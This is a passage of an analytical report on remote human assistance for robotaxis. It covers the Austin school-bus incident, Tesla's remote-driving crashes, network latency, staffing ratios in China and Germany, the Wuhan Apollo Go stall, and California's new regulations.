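These inputs are invented. Waymo has not explained how its ADS weighs an answer, and the NTSB has not reported how sure the Austin car was. But the pattern would hold for any reasonable numbers. A car has good grounds to disbelieve a "No" only if it was nearly certain beforehand or if assistants are often wrong, and in either case it had little reason to ask. (Waymo's cars do sometimes ask when they are already confident, so the bottom row isn't impossible.)

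Even so, a 4% chance that the bus is loading children is too high to justify driving past it. Waiting might take half a minute. Suppose the company treats passing an active school bus as 1,000 times as bad as waiting for no reason. The car should then go only if the probability is below about 0.1%. If the car put the probability at 80% before asking, it would need assistants who get such questions wrong less than once in 4,000. If they aren't that reliable, the car shouldn't act on a single "No", even though it can't show that the answer was wrong. It should keep watching the bus or ask somebody else.

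### Possible causes of the wrong answer

The NTSB has established the order of events but not why the assistant answered "No", and it has not yet determined the probable cause. When the investigation opened in January, CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses* gave a timeline of 12 to 14 months for the final report, while Koopman, in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, expected 12 to 24.

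The assistant may have had a poor view of the bus. The three cars that passed in the near westbound lane drove between the Waymo car and the bus, and traffic there could have briefly hidden the stop arms. The preliminary report doesn't describe what was on the assistant's screen. Colour blindness is unlikely to explain missing a red light, because Waymo tests applicants for it.

The prompt may also have contributed to the wrong answer. It combined two questions, whether the vehicle was a school bus and whether its signals were active, and "No" could answer either. An assistant who recognised the bus but couldn't see the lights had no obviously correct reply, unless the screen also offered an option like "not sure". Separate questions would at least have shown which part the assistant got wrong. A question about the action, such as whether the car should keep waiting, would have made the consequence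 of a "No" clearer.

Assistants also join a scene partway through. A driver on East Oltorf Street could have watched the bus slow down and extend its arms, while the assistant first had to work out what was happening. Human-factors researchers use the term situation awareness for noticing what is there, understanding it and anticipating what comes next. Waymo's assistants can rewind the video, but the NTSB has not reported whether this one did. Four drivers had passed the bus by the time the assistant replied, and someone new to the scene might have taken the moving traffic as a sign that there was no need to stop. Waymo could measure the effect of missing context by comparing error rates on similar questions with and without the earlier footage, but it has published no such figures.

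Time pressure is a plausible explanation for the wrong advice because Waymo grades its assistants on handling time as well as correctness. Inadequate training is also plausible, though an assistant can pass a certification test and still make a mistake on a live request. No public evidence supports either explanation in this case.

Markey's office also asked whether the assistant had a US driving licence and whether a slow connection had delivered outdated information. The NTSB has reported no finding on either question. Both explanations are less likely because the assistant was in Michigan. Markey's complaint about foreign licences concerned Waymo's staff in the Philippines, and the median one-way network latency from Waymo's US centres is about 150 milliseconds, which matters little to a stationary car. A longer delay could explain the assistant's answer if the assistant saw a picture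 from before the bus put out its arms, but the car had already stopped for the bus when it sent the request.

### Other mistakes and how to catch them

Markey asked the companies to describe every crash, near miss or disengagement that remote assistance had contributed to. Motional reported no such crashes or near misses. Waymo withheld its answer as confidential, two weeks before the NTSB published the Austin sequence. Tesla did not answer the question in its letter. Interiano replied for Aurora that its specialists only give advice and that the truck acts on it only when it can do so safely, but did not say whether the advice has ever been wrong. May Mobility and Zoox referred Markey to the crash reports they file with NHTSA.

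The Austin mistake would not have appeared in crash reports, because the car didn't hit anything. It was well documented because the bus had cameras that record vehicles passing its stop arms, and the school district was already reporting such incidents. Few other places have comparable monitoring. If an assistant wrongly tells a car it may enter a closed lane and nothing happens, the only record may be in the company's logs.

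Those logs could contain a fair number of mistakes even if assistants are very accurate. Given its staffing, Waymo could be handling anywhere from about 5,000 to 100,000 requests a day. If one answer in 10,000 were wrong, assistants would give a wrong answer every two days at the low end and ten a day at the high end. Many would be harmless, such as a mistaken report of litter on a seat, but spot checks would seldom find the serious ones. A company that reviewed a random 1% of its answers would find a mistake about every 200 days at the low end and every ten days at the high end. It would do better to review every answer that let a car pass a school bus, cross a dark junction or enter a closed road.

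The companies also differ in what they do after finding a mistake. Waymo's instant decertification may reduce carelessness, but it would not stop a confusing prompt from misleading the next assistant. Aurora investigates how the mistake happened and may change its software tools or procedures. May Mobility turns the event into a training simulation, counsels the assistant, and dismisses assistants who, despite correction, keep making mistakes or make a severe enough one.

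Other school bus cases are still under investigation, and it is unclear how many, if any, resulted from wrong advice. The NTSB is examining a 14 January incident involving a bus on a special-needs route, and Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle* reports another on 25 March. In November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query into 2,895 Waymo vehicles, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*. Most of the incidents under review happened after Waymo had finished its software update, and NHTSA has not yet determined their causes. If wrong answers from assistants caused many of them, correcting how the ADS handles priority vehicles would not have been enough to prevent them.

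Waymo told Reuters that it had received no citations since March 2026. That is encouraging, but the period includes the summer holidays, when few school buses run, and violations are cited only if someone notices them. Peña had earlier told CBS News that he was confident Waymo's cars were safer around school buses than human drivers. Five of the six vehicles that passed the Austin bus were not Waymo's, so human drivers are a low standard. A proper comparison requires the number of violations per encounter with a stopped school bus, and NHTSA asked Waymo in a December letter how often each of its vehicles had such an encounter.

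In November 2025, the Austin school district asked Waymo to stop operating during the hours when school buses were running. Waymo refused. A less disruptive safeguard would be to require two assistants to agree before a car passes a school bus, but let either one tell it to wait.

This would need very few extra staff. Waymo's cars meet thousands of school buses a week, according to Peña. If they meet 5,000 and a second assistant spends 30 seconds on each, the extra work comes to about 42 hours a week. That is less than 0.4% of the 11,760 hours a week needed to keep 70 assistants on duty around the clock. Even if it all fell within 20 hours of school runs, it would keep only about two assistants busy at a time.

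A second answer would help most if the two assistants made their mistakes independently. If each wrongly answered "No" once in 1,000 times, then both would do so only once in a million. But two people looking at the same blocked camera view, or reading the same ambiguous prompt, could easily make the same mistake. The second assistant would be more useful to Waymo if they saw a different camera angle or a few seconds of later video, and answered without knowing the first assistant's answer.

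## Tesla's remote driving and the limits set by delay

In the Austin school bus case, the remote assistant gave an answer and the automated driving system (ADS) drove. Of the seven companies that replied to Senator Markey, only Tesla also lets its remote assistants steer and accelerate robotaxis in service, at up to 10 mph. A delay of a few tenths of a second hardly affects advice, because the assistant needs seconds to look and reply, but the same delay can put a remotely driven car a metre or more ahead of where it appears on the remote driver's screen.

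### What Tesla's assistants can do

Tesla opened its Austin service in June 2025 with safety monitors in the cars. It began removing them on 22 January 2026, according to *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026), a newsletter critical of the company.

In Tesla's letter of 26 March 2026, Karen Steakley writes that when the automated driving system (ADS) or a rider asks for help, an assistant may advise the car, change its path or destination, reboot its systems, and lock or unlock its doors. A "nudge" moves the car a short distance forward or backward at low speed. Direct control is the last resort, and Tesla intends it to avoid the wait for a field worker or first responder to move the car by hand.

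The ADS has to grant the assistant control. Steakley writes in one answer that this can happen at 2 mph or less, and in another that the car must be stationary. Tesla's software checks the connection and the car's systems before accepting commands, and it limits speed and acceleration. Steakley does not say whether the ADS will still brake for an obstacle while the assistant is driving. She names the two centres, in Austin and Palo Alto, but does not give the number of assistants, so outsiders can't calculate a staffing ratio.

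Waymo's nearest equivalent to Tesla's remote driving is a tool that lets a specially trained agent prompt a stopped car to move at 2 mph, with the steering at fixed angles, from the adjacent lane onto the shoulder of a high-speed road. As of February 2026, Waymo had used it only in training.

Tesla's service has grown quickly since the letter. It reached Dallas and Houston in April, without safety drivers, according to OECD's *Tesla Launches Unsupervised Robotaxi Service in Dallas and Houston* (2026). On an earnings call in July, the company's AI chief claimed 380,000 unsupervised miles with "zero notable incidents", according to Compton's *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with ‘zero notable incidents’* (2026). By 18 October, the total was 3.1 million miles, according to Tesla figures in Tesla Mag's *3,1 millions de miles sans conducteur et zéro blessé* (2026). The same article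 lists 970 Tesla robotaxis on the Texas register a week later, while TecnoAndroid's *Robotaxi Tesla* (2026) gives 739 active vehicles in the state. Tesla's cars in the San Francisco Bay Area still carry a safety driver.

### Five crashes with a remote driver

Tesla has reported to NHTSA five crashes in which a person was driving the car remotely. Electrek's *Tesla remote operator crashed a ‘Robotaxi’ in Houston, NHTSA data shows* (2026) describes the first three, and UA.News' *Five Tesla crashes recorded in the US during remote control* adds the two from August.

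| Date and city | What happened | Speed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| July 2025, Austin | The ADS would not proceed. The remote driver turned left, mounted a kerb and hit a metal fence | 8 mph |
| January 2026, Austin | A safety monitor asked for help with navigation. The remote driver hit a construction barricade | 9 mph |
| May 2026, Houston | The car was leaving a dead-end road when it went onto a grassy slope and hit a hidden tree stump | 2 mph |
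| August 2026, Dallas | The car was between a concrete mixer and a parked SUV, and hit the SUV | 0.4 mph |
| August 2026, Austin | The car was passing between a utility pole and a dumpster, and hit the dumpster | 1 mph |

The last three crashes damaged only property. The one in Houston happened two months before the earnings call, so Tesla evidently didn't consider it notable.

Electrek points out that every remote intervention in Tesla's crash reports ended in a collision, but the reports include only crashes. If a remote driver gets a car out of a dead end without touching anything, Tesla has no crash to report. Tesla also doesn't publish the total number of takeovers, so the share that end in a collision can't be calculated from these reports.

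Without knowing how often remote drivers took over, we can't tell whether the crashes reflect a good record or a bad one. Motorhead puts Tesla's driverless mileage at nearly two million through September, a period that includes three of the five crashes. If a remote driver took over once every 1,000 miles, there were about 2,000 takeovers and about one in 670 ended in a crash, which would be respectable for maneuvering past obstacles such as dumpsters in tight spaces. If takeovers came only once every 20,000 miles, there were about 100, and about one in 33 ended in a crash.

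By Motorhead's count in late November, Tesla had reported 24 crashes of cars without a safety monitor, and remote drivers were involved in three of them. Remote drivers probably drove a far smaller share of the miles, but they took over where the ADS was already stuck and there was often little room to maneuver.

Anyone studying these crashes has to read the written accounts. Tesla marked the ADS "verified engaged" in all five reports but marked the driver as remote only in the last three, so a search for remote drivers would miss the two fastest crashes. The accounts became public only in May 2026, when Tesla stopped redacting them. Motorhead found no remote driver in more than 2,700 crash reports from Waymo and Zoox since 2021, as expected, because their staff don't drive the cars.

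A company that forbids remote driving has to send someone to any car that remote advice can't free, as Waymo did during the San Francisco power failure and on the Fourth of July. Remote driving might have moved some of those cars, though not one with a flat battery or traffic on all sides. It is worth risking a scraped bumper to clear the way for an ambulance half an hour sooner.

### Where the response time goes

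The delay that a waiting car experiences has four parts:

response time = latency to the centre + wait for a free assistant + time to judge and reply + latency back to the car

Waymo's median one-way latency is about 150 milliseconds (ms) for its US centres and 250 ms for those in the Philippines. If an assistant is free immediately and takes ten seconds to look and reply, the car gets its answer after 10.3 seconds from a US centre or 10.5 seconds from the Philippines, a difference of 2%.

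Queueing can add much more delay than distance does. In the earlier example of 1,000 vehicles, adding a tenth assistant to a team of nine cut the average wait for requests that had to queue from 45 seconds to 18. That 27-second reduction is over 100 times what moving the whole team from the Philippines to the United States would save.

McNamara argues in Waymo's letter that physical distance matters much less than distance through the network, since Waymo's US centres are over 1,000 miles apart and have the same latency. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey replies that the higher latency from abroad undermines this. Both observations are consistent with the speed of light in optical fibre, about 200 km per millisecond. At that speed, 1,000 miles adds only about 8 ms, which rounding can easily hide, while the roughly 11,000 km between California and the Philippines adds at least 55 ms.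 Markey's office is right that distance has an effect, but 100 ms is still a small part of an answer that takes seconds.

The office also argues that every millisecond matters when a car in sudden danger needs guidance. But a person who needs several seconds to understand a scene can't prevent a collision half a second away, however fast the network is. McNamara writes that Waymo doesn't design its remote assistance requests to prevent collisions, which the ADS must do alone.

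Delay is harder to handle just after a collision. Waymo's crash alerts should reach its staff in about 100 ms, but the ADS is designed to pull over with or without their confirmation. In Cruise's crash of October 2023, the car started moving again after about 50 ms, so even a 100 ms alert would have come too late. If a car had to stay stopped until someone had checked, a 300 ms alert would work about as well as a 100 ms one.

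### What the companies reported

Senator Edward J. Markey asked for average and worst-case latency, and his staff followed up by correspondence. The table combines information from the letters with the figures his staff obtained in the follow-up.

| Company | Typical one-way latency | Worst case |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Waymo, US centres | 150 ms (median) | Not reported |
| Waymo, Philippines | 250 ms (median) | Not reported |
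| May Mobility | 100–140 ms | 500 ms |
| Nuro | 200 ms | Not reported |
| Motional | 300 ms to the assistant, 80 ms back | Not reported |
| Zoox | Not reported | 333 ms |
| Aurora | Not reported | Not reported |
| Tesla | Not reported | Not reported |

Interiano gave Markey no latency figure for Aurora, arguing that its trucks drive safely without an answer from remote staff. That argument doesn't apply to Tesla, the only company in the table that allows remote driving, because its remote drivers depend on a continuous connection. Tesla has published no latency figure.

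An assistant at Motional sees the street as it was 300 ms ago, and the reply takes another 80 ms, for a total of 380 ms. Video from the car contains far more data than the reply, so it may take longer to prepare and send. Doubling a one-way delay to estimate the total can therefore be misleading. This method gives 300 ms for Waymo's US centres, 400 ms for Nuro and 500 ms for Waymo's Philippine centres.

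Typical latency figures also don't show how long the slowest transmissions take. A median of 150 ms means that half the transmissions took longer, possibly much longer. May Mobility's worst case is about four times its typical latency. An occasional half-second delay is harmless when giving advice, but a remote driver needs to know how often such delays occur and how long they last, because one may come in the middle of a turn.

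The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey cites a 2019 conference paper by Neumeier and colleagues for the claim that a delay of only 300 ms can make remote driving dangerous. The office doesn't specify a speed or whether the 300 ms is one-way or for the round trip. If it is one-way, only Motional's typical latency reaches the limit. If it is for the round trip, Waymo's US centres would be at the limit and Nuro and Motional above it. However, none of these companies allows remote driving, and the office found no research or federal standard that sets a latency limit for remote advice.

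### From delay to distance

In 300 ms, a car travels 1.3 metres at 10 mph and 4 metres at 30 mph. If a child steps off the kerb, the remote driver also needs time to react, and the car needs room to brake. The table assumes a reaction time of one second and firm braking on a dry road, at 7 metres per second squared.

| Speed | Distance in 300 ms of delay | Distance while the driver reacts | Braking distance | Total |
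| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 mph | 0.3 m | 0.9 m | 0.1 m | 1.2 m |
| 10 mph | 1.3 m | 4.5 m | 1.4 m | 7.2 m |
| 30 mph | 4.0 m | 13.4 m | 12.8 m | 30 m |

A driver in the car would stop in about 6 metres from 10 mph and 26 metres from 30 mph, so the delay makes up a modest share of the remote driver's stopping distance at either speed. The speed cap helps mainly by shortening the whole stop, to about 7 metres for a remote driver. It also makes a mistake less harmful, because a car at 10 mph has a ninth of the kinetic energy it has at 30 mph.

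Delay also affects steering. A car heading ten degrees off course drifts 23 cm sideways in 300 ms at 10 mph, and 70 cm at 30 mph. A car 1.9 metres wide in the middle of a 3.5-metre lane has 80 cm of room on each side. The driver also sees the effect of a correction late and may turn the wheel further while waiting. If so, the car turns too far, and the driver has to correct in the other direction. Waymo's tool avoids this problem by fixing the steering angle before the car moves.

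Tesla's crash reports give speeds of 8 and 9 mph for the first two crashes. At those speeds, a 300 ms delay would have added over a metre of travel, enough to turn a near miss into a collision. It would have added 5 cm in Dallas, where the car was moving at 0.4 mph, and 13 cm in the second August crash. The tree stump in Houston was hidden, so a faster connection wouldn't have revealed it.

Delay probably wasn't the main cause of the three slow crashes, although the reports don't give the latency. Judging a gap of a few centimetres through cameras is difficult even when the picture is current, and a remote driver can't feel the wheels begin to slip on grass. Tesla's speed cap limits the damage from such errors but doesn't make them much less likely. A system that stopped the car before contact would keep them from causing crashes, but if Tesla has one that works during remote driving, it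 didn't stop the cars from hitting an SUV, a dumpster and a fence.

### When the connection fails

When remote assistants only give advice, a lost connection is mostly an inconvenience, because the car can still pull over or stop by itself. Nuro's cars enter a safe state if they lose the connection completely. Motional's make a controlled stop if the connection drops while they are getting remote help, partly so that the company can keep track of its fleet. Waymo tells its assistants to escalate when latency rises significantly.

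A remotely driven car has no driver if its connection fails. The ADS could take over, but it gave up control because it couldn't resolve the situation, so the obvious response is to brake. The car must first detect that the connection has failed, which is difficult because a brief gap in the signal initially looks the same as a long one.

Suppose the car brakes after half a second without a signal. At 10 mph, it travels 2.2 metres before braking and another 1.4 metres while stopping, a total of about 3.7 metres with nobody in control. At 30 mph, the total is about 20 metres. A shorter wait would reduce these distances, but the car would then brake for every small interruption, which could make remote driving unusable on a poor mobile network. A low speed cap lets Tesla tolerate short interruptions because the car doesn't travel far during them.

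Steakley tells Markey that Tesla checks the connection's quality before a car accepts commands. That should prevent a remote driver from starting on a bad connection, but a connection can get worse seconds later. Markey also asked what happens when a connection fails or degrades, and Tesla's letter does not address that question.

Remote driving is also least dependable when many cars need it at once, because a power failure or a large crowd can strand cars and slow the mobile network at the same time. Those cars may have to wait for a field worker, so the company can't count on remote driving to replace its field crews in an emergency.

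### Stale advice

Advice can still cause harm if the street has changed since the assistant last looked at it. Network latency is usually a small part of the problem. Suppose an assistant sees a police officer wave the car forward, then spends eight seconds drawing a path around a fire engine. By the time the path reaches the car, the officer may have stopped its lane and be waving cross traffic through. The assistant's information is then more than eight seconds old, and at Waymo's typical latencies the network accounts for at most half a second of that.

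Live video makes this less likely, as long as the assistant checks the officer again before sending the path. The ADS can also reject the path if a van has moved into it. But as in the school bus case, the ADS may not detect a wrong answer when the road is clear and only the officer's signal has changed.

A company can reduce the risk by giving each answer an expiry time, counted from the last picture the assistant relied on. May Mobility says in its letter that it has controls to prevent its vehicles from executing expired commands, but it gives no time limit. The right limit depends on the question, because a row of cones will probably still be there in a minute, while an officer's signal may change in two seconds.

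With a two-second limit, even a 100 ms delay is noticeable. A round trip of 300 ms leaves the assistant 1.7 seconds to respond to the latest picture, and 500 ms leaves 1.5 seconds. If May Mobility's worst-case latency occurred in both directions, only one second would remain. If the answer arrives too late, the car should discard it and send a new request, which delays the passenger by a few seconds and requires the assistant to look at the scene again.

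## Ratios and legal requirements in China, Germany and the United States

Tesla has not published the size of its remote staff, and Waymo did so only after a senator asked. Robotaxi companies in China raise the subject themselves with investors. On a March 2026 earnings call, WeRide (2026) reported that its remote assistance ratio had gone from one person per ten vehicles in 2024 to one per 40, "making labor cost marginal".

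### What the Chinese ratios count

In its results release, WeRide attributes the change to an upgraded remote assistance system and to software that had become better at resolving rare situations. The company calls the figure a "human-to-vehicle ratio", so it is unclear whether the 40 vehicles are its whole fleet or only those on the road. If they are the whole fleet, WeRide's figure was close to Waymo's 43.

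With one assistant per ten vehicles, each vehicle can have at most six minutes of help an hour on average, compared with 90 seconds at one per 40. WeRide's cars may have come to need less help, or its assistants may have had a lot of idle time in 2024. As with Waymo, and for the same reason, the ratio isn't enough to tell which.

Pony.ai, a rival, also treats the ratio as a measure of progress. Its executive Wang Haojun, quoted by Longport, argued that counting interventions is moot once no driver is in the car, and that the scale of the service and the remote assistance ratio matter instead. *PONY AI Inc. Scales with 160% Robotaxi Revenues Growth YoY* reports a fleet of over 1,400 robotaxis and a target of more than 3,000 by the end of 2026. *PONY AI Inc. Reports First Quarter 2026 Financial Results* (2026) raises that target to over 3,500. If the ratio stayed the same, a fleet of that size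 would need about 2.5 times as many remote staff.

When a car from Apollo Go, the robotaxi service of the internet company Baidu, needs help, a remote driver in Baidu's Wuhan support centre responds, according to Stanford University's Center for Internet and Society (Stanford CIS). Sixth Tone describes safety operators in the city who observe how cars perform before they enter service and also send remote commands to avoid obstacles or accidents. A ratio for Apollo Go therefore counts remote drivers and perhaps some monitors, while WeRide's counts people who provide what it calls remote assistance. The two ratios would not be comparable, because remote driving takes more staff for the same number of requests.

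### What a higher ratio saves

A guideline from China's transport ministry requires at least one remote safety officer for every three vehicles (CGTN, 2024). *Apollo Go's robotaxi service in China a glimpse into future of transport*, a commentary in Pearls and Irritations, predicts that this will become one for every ten within five years. It estimates that the change could save 0.8 yuan per kilometre, or 8 yuan on a ten-kilometre trip. That would be a large saving for Apollo Go, whose passengers in Wuhan paid about 4 to 16 yuan for a trip of that length, according to Sixth Tone.

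The estimate also implies a cost for each remote worker. Let c be the cost per kilometre of a worker who looks after a single vehicle. Then:

c × (1/3 − 1/10) = 0.8 yuan, so c = 3.43 yuan

The table divides c by the number of vehicles each worker covers and assumes each vehicle drives 200 km a day. The last column compares the result with 394 yuan, the record daily net revenue per vehicle that Pony.ai reported for its newest model in Shenzhen.

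| Vehicles per remote worker | Labour cost per 10 km | Labour cost per vehicle per day | Share of 394 yuan |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 11.4 yuan | 229 yuan | 58% |
| 10 | 3.4 yuan | 69 yuan | 17% |
| 20 | 1.7 yuan | 34 yuan | 9% |
| 40 | 0.9 yuan | 17 yuan | 4% |
| 80 | 0.4 yuan | 9 yuan | 2% |

On these numbers, WeRide's move from ten vehicles per assistant to 40 saved about 51 yuan per vehicle per day. If all 1,125 robotaxis in its worldwide fleet drove every day at Chinese wages, the change would save about 21 million yuan a year, or 3% of the company's 2025 revenue. Doubling the ratio again would save less than 4 million yuan more. WeRide's claim that labour cost has become marginal is therefore believable, at least for remote staff. The company also has little to gain from a still higher ratio, and more reason to keep spare assistants for days when vehicles need more help than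 usual.

### The Wuhan stall of March 2026

On 31 March 2026, more than 100 Apollo Go robotaxis stopped in Wuhan, some of them in the middle lane of elevated ring roads with traffic passing on both sides. The city's traffic police began receiving reports of immobile cars at about 8:57 pm, according to *Apollo Go autonomous vehicles stall in Wuhan, causing traffic disruption* (Zhang, 2026). It was the first mass shutdown of robotaxis reported in China, according to *Passengers stranded in moving traffic after robotaxi outage in China's Wuhan* (Los Angeles Times, 2026).

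One passenger's screen showed a message that staff would arrive in five minutes. Nobody came, so the passenger pressed the SOS button, was told that staff were on their way, and eventually got out without help. Others were afraid to step into the traffic and called the police. Local media reported that some passengers were stuck for nearly two hours, according to The Standard's *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say*.

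The police blamed a "system failure" and reported no injuries. According to 凤凰网's *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), published 100 days later, the cars lost contact with Baidu's cloud platform, which triggered their minimal-risk strategy, and they stopped where they were. Several human drivers could not avoid them in time and rear-ended them.

In San Francisco, most cars could still reach Waymo's assistants, who had too many requests to answer. If the 凤凰网 account is right, the Wuhan cars had lost the connection that remote driving depends on, so a larger remote staff could not have moved them. The passenger who pressed the SOS button reached somebody, which suggests that a voice link still worked in at least one car, but that passenger needed someone who could get to the car. None of these accounts gives the number of remote operators on duty or describes what they tried to do.

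It is also unclear why other cars kept going. Singh's *Robotaxi chaos in China as Baidu cars stall mid-traffic after system glitch* puts Apollo Go's Wuhan fleet at more than 1,000 driverless vehicles, though the Los Angeles Times puts it in the hundreds. The other cars may have lost the connection too and driven on safely, in which case Baidu already had most of a solution, or they may never have lost it, in which case a wider outage could have stalled many more cars.

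Baidu suspended the Wuhan service on 1 April, and in early July most of the cars were still parked under covers. San Vicente (2026) reports in *La Chine autorise de nouveau la circulation des robotaxis après les incidents* that China's robotaxi authorisations came back into force later that month, after a suspension of several months.

### China's minimum ratio and draft standard

The ministry's minimum of one officer per three vehicles appears to conflict with WeRide's ratio of one per 40. A fleet of 1,125 vehicles would need 375 people on duty under the ministry's minimum, but only about 28 at WeRide's ratio. WeRide may count only the assistants who answer requests and leave out safety officers with other duties. Cities may also permit more vehicles per person than the national guideline does, or the ministry may not enforce it strictly. The explanation matters to investors because WeRide's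 labour costs would rise if regulators stopped accepting its ratio.

China has since drafted a mandatory national standard on the safety of automated driving systems that deals more directly with what happened in Wuhan. According to 凤凰网, drafters finished it on 16 June 2026 and submitted it for approval. When communication is unstable or remote assistance fails, the standard would require the vehicle's own system to respond reasonably and not leave the problem to remote staff. Its effect depends largely on how "reasonable" is interpreted, because a car can also stop in the middle lane of a ring road without remote help.

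### Germany's technical supervisor

German law defines the remote person's duties but does not set a number of vehicles per person. Since a 2021 amendment, the Road Traffic Act has allowed driverless vehicles in approved operating areas, provided that each has a technical supervisor (Technische Aufsicht), a natural person who can deactivate the ADS and approve manoeuvres. The supervisor does not have to watch the vehicle constantly, so one person can be responsible for several.

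If a lorry blocks the lane and the car can only pass by crossing a solid line, the car enters a minimal risk condition, because it has to obey traffic law by itself. It then proposes a manoeuvre and sends the supervisor the data needed to judge it, and the supervisor decides whether to approve it. The car must not carry out a manoeuvre that would endanger people, even if the supervisor orders it. The supervisor must also deactivate the ADS when the car signals that this is necessary, respond to signals about the car's technical condition, and contact the passengers immediately when the car enters a minimal risk condition.

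A question like the one in Austin, about whether a school bus's signals were active, doesn't fit this procedure well. The German supervisor decides on exceptions once the car has determined that it can't lawfully continue. If the car can't determine whether a rule applies, a supervisor who answers that question is helping it obey the law, which it is supposed to do alone under the Act.

The Act also requires the car to have a secure radio link to its supervisor and to enter a minimal risk condition if the link breaks. The cars in Wuhan appear to have responded this way. However, the Act defines that condition as one that gives other road users the greatest possible safety with due regard to the traffic, so a car that can reach the roadside should not stop in a middle lane.

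### California's rules of April 2026

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) updated its rules on 28 April 2026. The California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle’s April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026) describes the update as the most significant change since the DMV first permitted driverless cars in 2018. The rules define remote assistants and remote drivers much as J3016 does. The DMV revised the wording to match J3016 after companies objected to an earlier draft, according to its *Final Statement of Reasons*.

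California DMV's *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* lets a company assign each type of request only to people it has trained and certified for that type. Waymo already worked this way. Each person must hold a valid driver's licence, and the company must record the licence number and issuing jurisdiction. The licence clause does not specify a US licence, so it doesn't settle Markey's complaint about Waymo's assistants in the Philippines. California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* applies the same requirements to fleets in regular service.

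A company that wants to test or operate without a driver must also give the DMV a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that its vehicles do not pose an unreasonable risk. The company must describe what triggers remote assistance, the response times, what the assistant sees, the average and maximum latency, and how it tested that the service copes with those delays. Markey could not get a latency figure from Tesla or Aurora, but the DMV can require one from any company that applies. Tesla will have to provide this part of the safety case only when it seeks to remove the safety drivers from its Bay Area cars.

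The company must continuously monitor the link to each vehicle, using a redundant network, and describe what the vehicle does if the link weakens or fails. The provisions leave the design to the company and set no maximum latency or time limit for an assistant to respond to a vehicle.

The rules are much stricter about calls from the emergency services. Robotaxi companies must staff a dedicated telephone line so that somebody who knows the vehicle's situation answers within 30 seconds. Digital Policy Alert's *California Department of Motor Vehicles autonomous vehicle regulations* gives 1 July 2026 as the date this requirement took effect. An officer standing beside the car must be able to reach the staff just as quickly through a voice device. The staff must be able to immobilise the car, let the officer move it, or have it move as the officer directs. If officials send a message closing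 off an area, the company has two minutes to direct its fleet to leave or avoid it.

To enforce its rules, California's DMV can now limit a company's fleet size, operating area and speed, or the weather in which its cars may drive, according to *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*. It also collects data on system failures, immobilised vehicles and hard braking. These data replace the disengagement reports on which Goodall based his national estimate, which the DMV dropped because it found that they gave no meaningful insight into safety. The new failure reports cover only cases in which a test driver takes over after a malfunction. Neither the old nor the new reports count requests for remote assistance.

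### Bills in Congress and Sacramento

Federal law has no equivalent of California's rules on remote staff. When Senator Edward J. Markey published his findings in March 2026, his office promised a bill "soon" that would set standards for where remote assistants may work, their qualifications, latency and reporting. He does not appear to have introduced it yet.

Senator Markey introduced the AV Safety Data Act on 29 January, a few days before he opened his investigation. The bill would make NHTSA require companies to report miles travelled, unplanned stoppages and injuries, according to his office (2026). Representative Kevin Mullin of California introduced it in the House in July 2025. As its sponsors describe it, the bill would produce data on stops but set no standards for the people who respond to them.

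California's legislature has considered going further than the DMV. The bill described in California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1246 (Cortese)* (2026) would regulate remote assistants and remote drivers, local incident technicians, manual override systems and emergency procedures, with civil penalties for violations. The technicians are a useful addition because there were too few people who could reach the car on the Fourth of July in San Francisco, and for at least one passenger in Wuhan.

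### What each kind of rule would have caught

China's fixed ratio would have helped most in the San Francisco power failure. One person per three vehicles would have put 276 people on duty for the 829 Waymo cars in the affected area, well above the earlier estimate of 78 assistants for the busy hour at two minutes per request. But the same ratio would require 1,000 people on duty for Waymo's fleet of 3,000, instead of 70, and nearly all of them would be idle on an ordinary day. A ratio of one per 40 would be affordable, but it would provide only 21 people for the 829 cars. A fixed ratio also requires the same number of staff per car even when a company's cars need less help.

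More staff would not have helped in the other cases. In Austin, the assistant replied but gave the wrong answer. Tesla's cars hit obstacles while remote drivers were controlling them. In Wuhan, one officer per three vehicles would have given a fleet of 1,000 more than three officers for every stalled car, but none of them could have driven it without a connection.

California's 30-second rule targets a failure that a few dedicated staff could have prevented. San Francisco's dispatchers made 31 calls over about five hours. Even if each call had needed five minutes of conversation, the Erlang C formula shows that three people reserved for the line could have answered about 98% of them immediately. Those three would have to be kept separate from the staff who handle requests from the cars, or the next surge in requests would occupy them too.

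The two-minute rule would have let the city order Waymo's fleet away from the burning substation hours before the company suspended its service. It would have helped less with cars already waiting at dark traffic signals for an assistant's permission, because California sets no deadline for answering requests from the cars.

Licensing and certification would probably not have prevented any of these failures. Waymo's own certification did not prevent the wrong answer in Austin. The requirement may still raise standards at companies that train their staff less thoroughly, and certification records would help an investigator find out whether an assistant was qualified to handle a particular request.

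A duty to report would have made some of the incidents easier to measure, though it would not have prevented any of them. The AV Safety Data Act, for example, would make unplanned stoppages a routine statistic. How much the public learned would depend on how stoppages were defined. The DMV's explanation of "immobilization" refers to manual intervention, such as a person driving the car away. If only stops that require such intervention count, Waymo's total for the power failure could fall from 1,593 to about 63.

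Neither measure would have revealed the wrong answer in Austin, because the car never got stuck. In California, a police officer who saw such a violation could send the company a notice of noncompliance, but the officer could not tell that a remote assistant had caused it. To find such errors, regulators would have to ask companies how often assistants' answers are wrong. For Tesla, they would also need the number of remote takeovers.

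None of these rules covers the Cruise crash of October 2023, because the car moved again before remote staff could connect. Preventing that movement would take a rule like the one Koopman suggested, under which a car may not move after a collision until remote staff approve.

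## What the need for help says about reliability

Regulators could write better rules for remote assistance if they knew how well the cars would drive without it. The published figures don't show this. Waymo reports crashes per mile, but its cars drove all of those miles with assistants on duty. Cruise reported the miles between requests for help. Neither company has published what would have happened after each request if no help had come.

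### Why one measure doesn't give the others

The rate of help requests can be a misleading measure of a robotaxi's reliability. One car might request help every five miles, usually to confirm a plan that was already right, while another requests it every 500 miles because its software rarely detects when it has misread the road. The second car looks 100 times better by request count. Without remote assistants, the first car would mostly lose time, and the second would keep having the crashes it already has.

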